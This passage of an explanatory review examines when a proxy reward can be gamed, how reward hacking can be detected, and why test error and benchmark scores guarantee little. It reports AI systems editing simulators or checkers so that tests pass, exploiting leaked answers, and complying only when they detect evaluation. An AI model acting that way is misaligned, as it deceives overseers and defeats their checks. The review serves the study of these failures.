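Detection based on ratings also requires that raters see what happened. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error 2, and a hidden failure 0. A rater who sees no error and thinks success is 80% likely will value the outcome at 8. If training moves the agent from reporting failures to hiding them, the true return falls from 2 to 0 while the rater's estimate rises from 2 to 8. A detector that relies on these ratings would report an improvement. Lang and colleagues also consider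 a designer who knows exactly what raters believe and corrects for it. In some environments this recovers the true return up to a constant, but in others very different return functions still fit all the feedback.

#### Inferring the reward from what people do

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* why inferring the true reward from how people act, rather than from ratings, runs into the same difficulty. They model a person as a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour. A planner that maximizes a reward function R produces the same actions as one that minimizes −R. The same behaviour therefore fits both a person who wants R and pursues it competently and one who wants the opposite and gets everything wrong.

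Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second explanation isn't much more complicated than the first, at least if complexity means the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program. Some degenerate explanations, such as a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward, may even be simpler than the sensible one. Excluding them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about how people's choices relate to what they want that can't come from observation alone.

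Using ratings also requires an assumption of this kind. The standard model assumes that raters are more likely to pick the better option. If they were more likely to pick the worse one, the same data would imply the negative of the reward. The direction of this assumption is uncontroversial for most tasks, but raters may also prefer long or confident answers for reasons the designers don't share. A detector that uses their ratings then has the same bias as a reward model trained on them.

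### Showing that a proxy is hackable and showing that it isn't

Most detectors need much less than the whole reward function. To tell whether a particular run has gone wrong, a detector only needs to know which of two policies has the higher true return, and a modest sample can show that. The invented language model B, for example, learned to pad its answers. If a reliable grader scores 50 of its answers from before training and 50 from after, the expected drop is 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.2. The grader only has to score these 100 answers correctly and doesn't need a formula for answer quality.

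Writing down a safe reward function in advance can require far more information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much a proxy must reveal about the true reward for a very capable optimizer to stay above a safety threshold. The bound is the product of two factors. The first is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out an acceptable outcome. The second is 1 divided by the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The second factor matters because the proxy has to cover many alternatives in case the preferred outcome is unattainable.

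For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline (roughly what optimizing an unrelated reward function achieves) is 0.01, the first factor is about 2.3 bits. If the chance is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. If it is one in a trillion, the proxy needs about 290 gigabytes. The theorem assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about that of another, which is unrealistic. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting groups of outcomes share a reward, and argue that the requirement can remain just as large.

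One of their examples is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. To reduce outages, it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The designers could rule out either trick once they noticed it, but they couldn't have listed all such tricks beforehand. A detector has the easier task of recognizing the trick the agent used, although someone has to check for it before it causes a blackout.

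#### What a witness adds

A witness proves that the proxy is hackable, but that was almost certain already. On the large sets of policies that Theorem 1 covers, practically every reward model is hackable, including those that no policy goes on to game. A test for hackability alone would give the same result for reward models that are gamed and those that aren't, so its result shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the chance of gaming.

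A witness consisting of the base policy and the trained policy shows that the training run gamed the proxy, but a witness consisting of two policies that training would never produce shows very little. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* therefore collects human comparisons between trajectories from the policy that optimizes the proxy and trajectories from a reference policy, and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy.

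Even then, a misranked pair of trajectories doesn't show whether the proxy overvalued the worse trajectory or undervalued the better one. The method favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward, on the assumption that human-designed proxies usually set rewards too high. If that assumption is wrong, further comparisons have to correct the resulting error.

#### Why agreement is weaker evidence

Finding that the proxy and the true reward agree on a thousand pairs of policies, or even a million, doesn't show that the proxy is unhackable. If the true reward differs from the proxy by a small enough amount, the two agree on every pair compared, because each comparison has some margin. But almost any such difference makes the two functions inequivalent, and by Theorem 1 they are then hackable.

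Agreement on a pair of policies limits how far apart the two reward functions can be, and some pairs limit this much more than others. With one prompt and three possible responses, the visit counts lie in a plane, and each reward function is a direction in it. If moving from one policy to another raises the true reward, the true reward's direction is within 90 degrees of that move. A move straight along the proxy's direction therefore shows only that the true reward is within 90 degrees of the proxy. If two moves at 80 degrees to the proxy's direction, one on either side, both raise the true reward, it must be within 10 degrees of the proxy. The proxy is then still hackable, but few of the directions that raise it lower the true reward.

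The most informative pairs are therefore policies that behave very differently but get nearly the same proxy return. Pairs that the proxy separates easily, such as a competent policy and a random one, are little help in judging whether further optimization is safe. More possible responses mean more dimensions, so narrowing down the true reward takes more pairs.

Exact measurements of true return would be more useful than agreement about order. Return is linear, so the exact true returns of enough policies determine the true return of every other policy. In the example with three responses, three policies are enough if they don't lie on one line. The number required grows with the number of possible responses. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, so the test is finite but impossible to carry out in practice.

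Under stronger assumptions, a short test can be sufficient. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2020) looks for a short, fixed list of questions that any aligned robot passes and any misaligned robot fails, where a robot is aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. The paper proves that such a test exists if the robot acts optimally for some reward function of its own, and if the human's and the robot's reward functions are both weighted sums of the same known features. The questions can simply be which of two trajectories the robot prefers. Each answer places the robot's weights on one side of a plane, and a finite number of planes can bound the set of weights for which the robot is aligned.

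This is consistent with the argument about a thousand pairs. Different reward functions can have the same best policies, so Brown and colleagues don't need the two functions to rank all the other policies in the same order. Their guarantee also assumes that the tester knows the true reward. If the tester can only ask which action the robot would take, exact verification is impossible.

#### A finite list of checkpoints

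Developers often save copies of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and want to know which one to use. They can find out by measuring each checkpoint's true return. Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs, but 20 measurements are enough to rank them all. If the list is unhackable, the latest checkpoint with the highest proxy return is also at least as good as the others by the true reward. If the list is hackable, the measurements show where the order first reverses.

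The result covers only these 20 policies. One more update produces a policy outside this set, and the proxy may rank it above the last checkpoint even though it is worse. Neighbouring checkpoints may also differ by less than the evaluation's sampling error.

The policy must also behave the same way during evaluation as it does in use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that when models can recognize signs of testing, one that always complies and one that complies only during tests can produce exactly the same test results. To show that such models are possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. It complied less reliably when the prompt only implied one.

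Santos-Grueiro describes a separate problem from the unknown true reward. Evaluators may know exactly what counts as good behaviour and still not know how the model behaves elsewhere. In the argument with two true rewards, the observer knows exactly how both policies behave but can't tell which is better. Better graders would help with an unknown true reward, but they wouldn't help evaluators learn how the model behaves elsewhere.

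### Are the theorems about optimization or about detection?

The hackability theorems arguably concern only optimization. Skalse and colleagues ask when it is safe to optimize a proxy, and their definition of hackability doesn't involve an observer, data or an alarm. They conclude that, in practice, developers have to prevent hacking by limiting the policies that training can reach, limiting the optimization, or using methods that don't optimize a reward function. Hackability also doesn't depend on the training run, whereas a useful detector has to respond differently to good and bad runs.

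Researchers who build detectors nevertheless cite the 2022 paper for their definition of reward hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) and the work on gradient fingerprints both do so, and both describe the true reward as "often unavailable". In both, a policy hacks the reward when it exploits a loophole in the proxy and performs poorly by the true reward, whereas Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. The detection papers borrow the useful distinction between proxy and true reward, but their definition does not depend on Theorem 1.

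*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) states the theorem as allowing no unhackable pair unless one of the reward functions is constant, and concludes that every non-trivial proxy has exploits. Like the abstract of the 2022 paper, this version omits the case of equivalent reward functions, though that hardly matters in practice. The word "exploits" is a bigger problem because it suggests weaknesses that a policy will find and use. The theorem guarantees only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, possibly by a tiny amount. The 2026 paper also applies the idea to user requests, treating the user's full intention as the true reward and the written prompt as the proxy. The analogy is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove anything about it until someone specifies both as reward functions over the same policies.

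Still, the theorems imply that no auditor of an imperfect reward model can correctly conclude that every increase in its score is safe for every policy. Nor is a rising score proof of improvement, even among policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy or very close to the base policy, because Theorem 1 applies to those sets too. A sound verdict has to name the policies it covers and rest on evidence about their true returns, or on assumptions strong enough to replace that evidence.

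The theorems don't identify a symptom that a detector could look for. They also don't estimate how often training reaches a reversal or how much a reversal lowers the true reward. Answering those questions requires assumptions about how the optimizer moves through the set of policies.

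## What changes when the optimizer is not ideal?

The hackability theorems apply to weak optimizers as much as to perfect ones, so they cover ordinary, imperfect training. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search that tends to move towards higher proxy return, even if it never reaches a local optimum.

They chose this because reinforcement learning is hard to predict. Training often settles on a mediocre policy rather than the best one, but it can also improve suddenly. Their example is Half-Cheetah, a much-studied simulated running task, where better optimization produced a cartwheeling gait that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

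### What other results assume

Results that predict more than the hackability theorems also rest on more assumptions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that leave out some things people value. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a model from the economics of employment. The two papers' assumptions differ from each other and from those of the earlier work.

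| Result | Assumption about the optimizer | Conclusion | If the optimizer is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | It tends towards higher proxy return | The proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order | Still true |
| Karwowski and colleagues, on why true reward falls | It always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest (steepest ascent) | True reward can rise and then fall | It may stop before the fall |
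| Laidlaw and colleagues, definition of a hackable proxy | It finds an optimal policy for the proxy | The proxy is hackable if that policy is worse than the base policy | The verdict may not fit the policy that training produced |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, bound on true return | None, but the policy stays within what the base policy sometimes does | True return can't fall below a certain level | Still true |
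| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | It takes any route, but eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go | True value ends up very low | It may never reach the loss |
| Wang and Huang | It divides its effort in the best way for its incentives | It neglects qualities that the evaluation omits | It may not have reached the predicted division |

Laidlaw and colleagues use "hackable" more narrowly than Skalse and colleagues do. A proxy can rank many pairs of policies wrongly and still have an optimal policy that beats the base policy.

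By assuming steepest ascent, Karwowski and colleagues can explain why true reward often rises before it falls. A policy that starts inside the set of achievable visit counts can at first move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Eventually the path reaches a boundary of the set and has to follow it, then reaches another and turns again. Each turn may send it in a direction that lowers true reward. Later boundaries are riskier because the path meets them more nearly head-on, so following them gains little proxy reward per step and can lose a lot of true reward.

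### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with several attributes that a person values, where limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy counts only some of these attributes. The optimizer can use any algorithm that changes the world gradually, but they make the strong assumption that it continues until the proxy is as high as it can go.

One of their examples is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the attributes' squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with high diversity and well-being (the starting values are invented).

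| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting value | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

On this path, the true value doesn't fall below its starting level until the proxy has reached 99% of its maximum. An optimizer that stops at 98% leaves the designers better off than they were at the start, and by the base-policy standard it hasn't gamed the proxy.

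Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to the last row. It assumes that sufficiently extreme states of the world are always either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, full optimization pushes the true value below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem doesn't cover a run that stops early.

Stopping early isn't automatically safe, though. If the system raises revenue from 1 to 1.1 and wastefully lets diversity drop from 7 to 0, the proxy improves slightly while the true value falls from 16 to 9.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough gains in the proxy are real gains if the optimizer is efficient, which rules out such waste, and the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the current margin. A weak optimizer may thus look trustworthy only because it hasn't yet raised the proxy beyond the range where this holds.

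### Early measurements of how often gaming happens

The 19.3% figure from Karwowski and colleagues comes from 30,400 simulated cases. The environments were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, smaller grids with a cliff, branching trees, and random worlds of up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions, called one of them the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They computed policies for each proxy at 27 levels of optimization strength. They counted any drop in true return, however small, from its earlier peak to its value at full strength.

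The simulations weaken the optimizer either by adding a bonus for randomness or by making it choose better actions only somewhat more often than worse ones. Both methods work out good behaviour precisely and then make it more random. Real training can also get stuck or find something by luck, which these simulations don't reproduce.

The percentage also depends on the mixture of proxies. Drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, but the angle between the two explained only about 8% of the variation in drop size. The number of states made no significant difference. So 19.3% describes this collection of random problems and can't be used as the chance that a particular reward model will be gamed.

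Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used more realistic tasks: traffic control, COVID-19 response, blood glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies by hand and trained agents of increasing size. As the agents grew, true reward fell in five of the nine settings, suddenly in four of them.

In one traffic task, an agent controls a car that must merge onto a highway. The true reward penalizes commuting time, but the proxy rewards average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which raises the average speed because the many cars on the highway keep moving fast, but the stopped car never merges. Pan and colleagues call such a jump to a different kind of behaviour a phase transition, and someone extrapolating from the smaller networks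 would not have predicted it.

Even the count of five depends on how one measures the optimizer's strength. Pan and colleagues mainly varied network size, and by that measure neither Riverraid proxy made the true reward fall. But when they trained longer on a Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement, the true reward rose and then fell.

#### Detecting the change without the true reward

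Because the transitions came with little warning, Pan and colleagues also proposed a detection task. The detector receives a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, and has to classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. One of the researchers used the true reward to label the policies and excluded the ambiguous ones, leaving 74 policies across five subtasks.

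Pan and colleagues tested three baseline detectors, which measured how differently the trusted policy and the unknown policy would act in the same situations. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. The scores ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one subtask. On the COVID-19 task, the detector that averaged one measure of difference scored 45.2%, while one that used the range of another measure scored 88.1%. Without labelled examples, an observer would have had no good way to choose between them.

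Any detector needs outside information about the true reward. The trusted policy supplies this, but only about one policy, and another policy can differ from it by being better. The trusted policies were also weakly optimized. Pan and colleagues picked small or medium-sized networks because those did reasonably well without gaming the proxy. This approach needs a weaker policy known to be good, and it gets harder to use as the strong policy's legitimate behaviour diverges from the weak one's.

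### Newer measurements with language models

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to these experiments, and it has an exact true reward. Language models received an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another. The proxy rewarded passing the check, which a model could do by solving the puzzle or by changing the puzzle or the checker. The true reward, which the researchers kept out of training, was whether the answer solved the original puzzle.

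Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several began to within about 100 steps. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

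Both experiments used the same loophole and reinforcement learning method, but training started from different policies, as with the invented models A and B. A small change in the earlier training data was enough to alter the result of two out of eight, so that figure, like 19.3%, is not a base rate.

Other studies measure how often a finished model exploits a loophole. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as reading a file that contained the answers. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. This is consistent with stronger optimization causing more exploitation, although the two models' later training also differed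 in other ways.

Thaman also made the honest solution harder without changing the available shortcuts. The typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including the two that had scored 0%. Those two reached only 1.8% and 1.2%. The increase isn't statistically significant for either model alone, but the pattern across all 13 is. Closing loopholes cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. An exploit rate therefore depends on the model, task and environment together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, advises against pooling such rates into one number.

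### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang try to predict which qualities will suffer, rather than how often gaming occurs. They start from a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people paid for what is easy to measure put less effort into what isn't. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI agent divides limited effort among N qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only K of them. More effort improves each quality, with diminishing returns.

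Let wᵢ be the true importance of quality i and rᵢ the weight the evaluation gives it. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if quality i had the weight

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

The *distortion index* Dᵢ is this weight divided by wᵢ. Qualities outside the evaluation all have the lowest index, 1 − λ, and Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into them.

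For example, suppose accuracy, pleasantness and candour about uncertainty each have a true weight of 1. The evaluation gives pleasantness a weight of 3 and accuracy a weight of 1.2, and ignores candour. Let λ be 0.5, and let each quality grow with the square root of the effort put into it.

| Quality | Distortion index | Best share of effort | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 2.0 | 33% | 73% |
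| Accuracy | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Candour | 0.5 | 33% | 5% |

The index ranks the three qualities correctly. But Wang and Huang also claim that a covered quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1, and accuracy is a counterexample. Its index is 1.1, yet it gets too little effort because pleasantness takes up so much of the budget. The correct cut-off depends on how much the value of an extra unit of effort has changed for the agent, so finding it requires solving for the whole allocation.

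Wang and Huang's model also uses "reward hacking" in an unusual sense, because it compares the agent with the ideal allocation, and falling short of that is nearly inevitable. Suppose the base policy had spent 90% of its effort on pleasantness and 5% on each of the others. Moving to the agent's shares in the table would raise the true value from 1.40 to 1.54. Wang and Huang would call this reward hacking even though it improves on the base policy.

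#### What the index needs to know

Wang and Huang say that developers can compute the index before deployment. They can estimate rᵢ from the reward model's gradients, or by varying outputs and seeing how the score changes. They can estimate λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. But wᵢ is part of the true reward, which is unknown, and Wang and Huang propose getting it from experts or user studies. The index's predictions therefore still depend on partial knowledge of what people value.

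The index doesn't depend on wᵢ for qualities outside the evaluation, so developers only have to know that the quality exists. That may be the most useful part of the proposal, though the ranking can't include a quality that nobody thought to list.

For realistic reward models, the weights also change from one output to another, and Wang and Huang define the index by the gradients at the agent's final allocation. Developers can examine that allocation after training but would have to guess it beforehand. The paper has no experiments. It cites flattery and excessive length as patterns that its model explains, but both were already well known.

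### What an observer can learn from a run without gaming

Existence theorems don't establish how often gaming occurs, and measured rates don't transfer easily to other settings. If developers optimize a reward model for a while, check the results and find no gaming, that is evidence about a stronger optimizer only to the extent that the weaker one was likely to reveal the problem.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a strong optimizer would game a certain reward model. If the strong optimizer would game it, a weaker one has a 20% chance of gaming it too. If the strong optimizer wouldn't, neither would the weaker one. After seeing the weaker optimizer run without gaming, the observer should lower the estimate only from 50% to 44%. If the 20% chance were 90% instead, the estimate would fall to 9%.

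There are several reasons to expect the less informative case. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, four of the five falls in true reward were sudden. Karwowski and colleagues found that the closer a proxy is to the true reward, the later the true reward tends to peak, so with a fairly good reward model, true reward can rise for a long time and then fall. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, agents start working to make their output harder to evaluate, but their argument for this threshold is incomplete.

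A lack of gaming may also mean that the model hasn't found the loophole yet. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games. The solution was hidden somewhere they could find it. They often needed several games to find it, and once they had cheated, they were much more likely to cheat again. A test that stopped after two or three games would have recorded many of them as honest.

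## Does low test error show that a reward model is safe to optimize?

Before optimizing a reward model, developers usually test it on human comparisons held back from training, checking how often it picks the response that people preferred. These comparisons supply outside information about the true reward, at least for the test examples. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a small enough test error guarantees a good policy, but for realistic tasks the required error is usually far too small to reach.

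### When a test result is a guarantee

Let D be the distribution that the training and test examples come from. Fluri and colleagues measure a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward on D, divided by the range of the true reward. An error of 0.01 means that scores are off by 1% of the range on average. They measure the resulting policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. An *error-regret mismatch* occurs when a reward model has low error on D but a policy optimal for it has high regret.

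A data distribution D is *safe*, for an allowed error ε and an allowed regret L, if whenever a reward model's error on D is at most ε, every policy that is optimal for that reward model has regret below L. A single reward model that violates this condition makes D unsafe.

Theorem 3.1 gives a positive result when D gives every action in every state some probability. For any allowed regret L above zero, a small enough error then makes D safe. Suppose the policy gives one response to a single prompt, and the reward model scores response b highest when response a is truly the best. Since b scores at least as high as a, the errors on these two responses add up to at least the true gap between them. If the rarest response has probability d in the data, these errors add at least d times the gap to the average error ε. When the responses cover the full reward range, the regret is therefore at most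 ε/d, so an error below d × L is small enough.

Proposition 3.2 gives a bound for tasks with any number of steps. D is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in D) × L

The range of J is the difference in true return between the best and the worst policy. In the one-step task, γ is 0 and the two ranges are equal, so the bound differs from the simple argument's bound only by the factor of √2. Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to that factor.

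If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and the allowed regret is 0.1, the reward model's error must be below about 7 in 100 million. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 42 million random test examples, even if no error could exceed the full reward range and the reward model scored every example exactly right. For a real language model with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so the error would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁷¹.

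A similar positive result holds for training with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. If the base policy isn't already optimal under the true reward and the penalty, a small enough reward-model error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the base policy. That would rule out gaming by the base-policy standard, but the error again has to be small enough on data that cover everything.

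### A rare answer style

Fluri and colleagues illustrate the negative results with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, and some, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, will be very rare in the data. The numbers below are invented.

| Response to a dangerous request | Share of the data | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
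| Refusal | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer in plain text | 39.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer with cat emojis | 0.01% | 0 | 1.1 |

The reward model's average error is 0.011% of the reward range, and it misranks about one in 8,000 random pairs of responses. A test set of 2,000 responses has an 18% chance of including any in the cat-emoji style. But the policy that maximizes this reward model always gives the harmful answer in that style, so its regret is 1.

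Proposition 3.3 generalizes the example. It shows that D is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and D gives a total probability of less than ε to the state-action pairs that the policy visits. A reward model could assign the highest true reward to all of these pairs and be correct everywhere else. No policy can score higher under this reward model, so the bad policy is optimal for it. The errors are at most the full reward range and affect less than a fraction ε of the data, so the average error is below ε.

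Developers could add more emoji answers to the data, but other styles would then have a smaller share. Suppose there are 100 harmful styles with no responses in common, and the allowed error is 1%. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one style has a share of 1% or less. A reward model can be completely wrong about that style and still pass the test. In such a case, every data distribution is unsafe (Corollary 3.4). Developers can avoid this by requiring a smaller error, which leads back to the first bound.

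#### Why a KL penalty doesn't restore the guarantee

Theorem 6.1 applies to RLHF with a KL penalty when the compared responses come from the base policy and that policy gives every response some probability. If, for every prompt, the policy gives at least one bad response a low enough probability, the data are unsafe for any mix of prompts. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet this condition because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

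The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain this. Suppose β is 1 and the reward model gives all responses but one the same score. If the remaining response has a base probability of one in a million, it must score 13.8 points higher than the others to reach a probability of 50% after training. At one in a billion, it must score 20.7 points higher. Making the response a thousand times rarer raises the required lead by only half, but reduces the weight of its error in the test average by a factor of a thousand. For a sufficiently rare response, an error large enough to overcome the penalty has almost no effect on the test result.

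This calculation assumes that scores have no upper limit. If no response could outscore the others by more than 10 points, the one-in-a-billion response could reach a probability of only about 2 in 100,000 under the same penalty. A KL penalty combined with a limit on scores can thus give protection, but a low average error doesn't ensure that scores are limited.

### What the result means for an auditor

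Unlike the hackability theorems, the results of Fluri and colleagues establish what can be inferred from evidence, in this case a measured error. A data distribution is safe if the auditor can validly infer low regret from low error on it. Their results therefore apply to auditing as well as to optimization.

On unsafe data, low test error doesn't show that a reward model is safe to optimize, because a harmless model and a harmful one can both have an average error below ε. The harmless one might be the true reward, which has zero error. A larger test set measures the average error more precisely, but an auditor who checks only whether it is below ε still can't tell the two models apart. Checking individual errors can reveal more, since one harmful answer with a very high score is a stronger warning than many small errors with the same average.

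"Unsafe" means that there is no guarantee for the data and the chosen thresholds, so the particular reward model that passed the test may still be perfectly good. The definition also assumes an ideal optimizer that finds an optimal policy for the reward model. An ordinary training run might never find the cat emojis.

Theorem 3.5 in Fluri and colleagues' paper gives an exact test for whether data are safe when there is no penalty. The probabilities in D must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. But writing down the inequalities requires the true reward function and the set of deterministic policies with regret of at least L, and an auditor who had both wouldn't need to infer anything from a test score.

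### How likely is the worst case?

In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri stresses that the analysis ignores how likely training is to produce the harmful reward model. Deep learning often does better than its worst case, and it isn't yet known how much these failures explain the errors seen in practice. A reward model that has learned to penalize harmful answers in many styles may well penalize the emoji version too, even if that version wasn't in its training data. Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current techniques aren't mature enough for high-stakes uses, which seems about right.

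A better learning method can't remove the problem entirely. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learner, including those that don't output a reward function from the assumed class, some admissible true reward forces a regret of at least order √(Cε), plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. Here ε is the average squared error of the best available approximation to the true reward, and C is larger when the data cover the relevant behaviour less well. If C is 100 and ε is 0.0001, √(Cε) is 0.1. This is still a worst case, but over true rewards rather than over the mistakes a reward model might make.

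An error can also be too rare to be dangerous, because reinforcement learning is unlikely to sample and reinforce a response that the base policy almost never produces. The dangerous errors are rare enough for a test to miss but common enough to appear in training. Many errors could fit that description, because training samples far more responses than a test does. If a response has a probability of one in 100,000, a test set of 2,000 responses has a 2% chance of including it, while a training run that samples a million responses will produce it about ten times even if the policy doesn't change.

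### Do benchmark scores predict what happens after optimization?

Public benchmarks apply the same kind of test to many reward models, and several studies have compared the scores with the policies that the reward models produce. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, maths and safety. On most questions, the reward model must pick the one acceptable response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. They tested 113 reward models and used each to choose the best of 16 responses on other tasks, including maths and coding. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result on these tasks was 0.87.

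The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models, starting from an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to around 60. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts. Some of the reward models with top benchmark scores did badly for this reason. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

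The difference between using a reward model for best-of-16 sampling and using it for reinforcement learning fits the theorems. Best-of-16 can multiply a response's probability by at most 16, so a one-in-a-million response stays rare however high its score. Reinforcement learning can make that response the usual answer. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so a run that improved and then collapsed would still have looked successful. Their results are therefore better evidence about how to choose a reward model than about how to avoid gaming.

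#### Accurate but slow

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be of little use in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, depend on differences in score between the responses the policy is likely to give. If a reward model gives three such responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in the right order, its accuracy is perfect, but the differences are too small to provide much training signal.

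They measure the spread of these scores by variance and prove a lower bound on the time it takes to raise the proxy or the true reward by a given amount. The bound scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model can be a poor choice for another.

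To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was 100% accurate, but training Pythia on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first few rounds, training on some of the reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly.

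Slow learning differs from gaming because a policy that barely changes doesn't get much worse. A weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the final policy therefore doesn't show that accurate reward models are easily gamed. Razin and colleagues expect more accurate reward models to be less prone to gaming, other things being equal.

However, their experiment also shows how a standard test can mislead auditors. A reward model trained only on the existing dataset was 76.2% accurate on responses from that dataset but 58.7% accurate on the policy's own responses. A reward model trained only on the policy's own responses was 63.0% and 66.0% accurate, respectively. A standard test on the existing dataset would favour the first model, but training policies with reward models of that kind worked poorly and tended to cause gaming.

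#### Closer tests predict better

Other studies also find that general benchmarks poorly predict reinforcement learning results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and RLHF results among the top reward models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also found a negative correlation for RewardBench 2, while accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted results substantially better.

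*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train one language model on multilingual prompts. Scores on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while scores on CARE, a benchmark for cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

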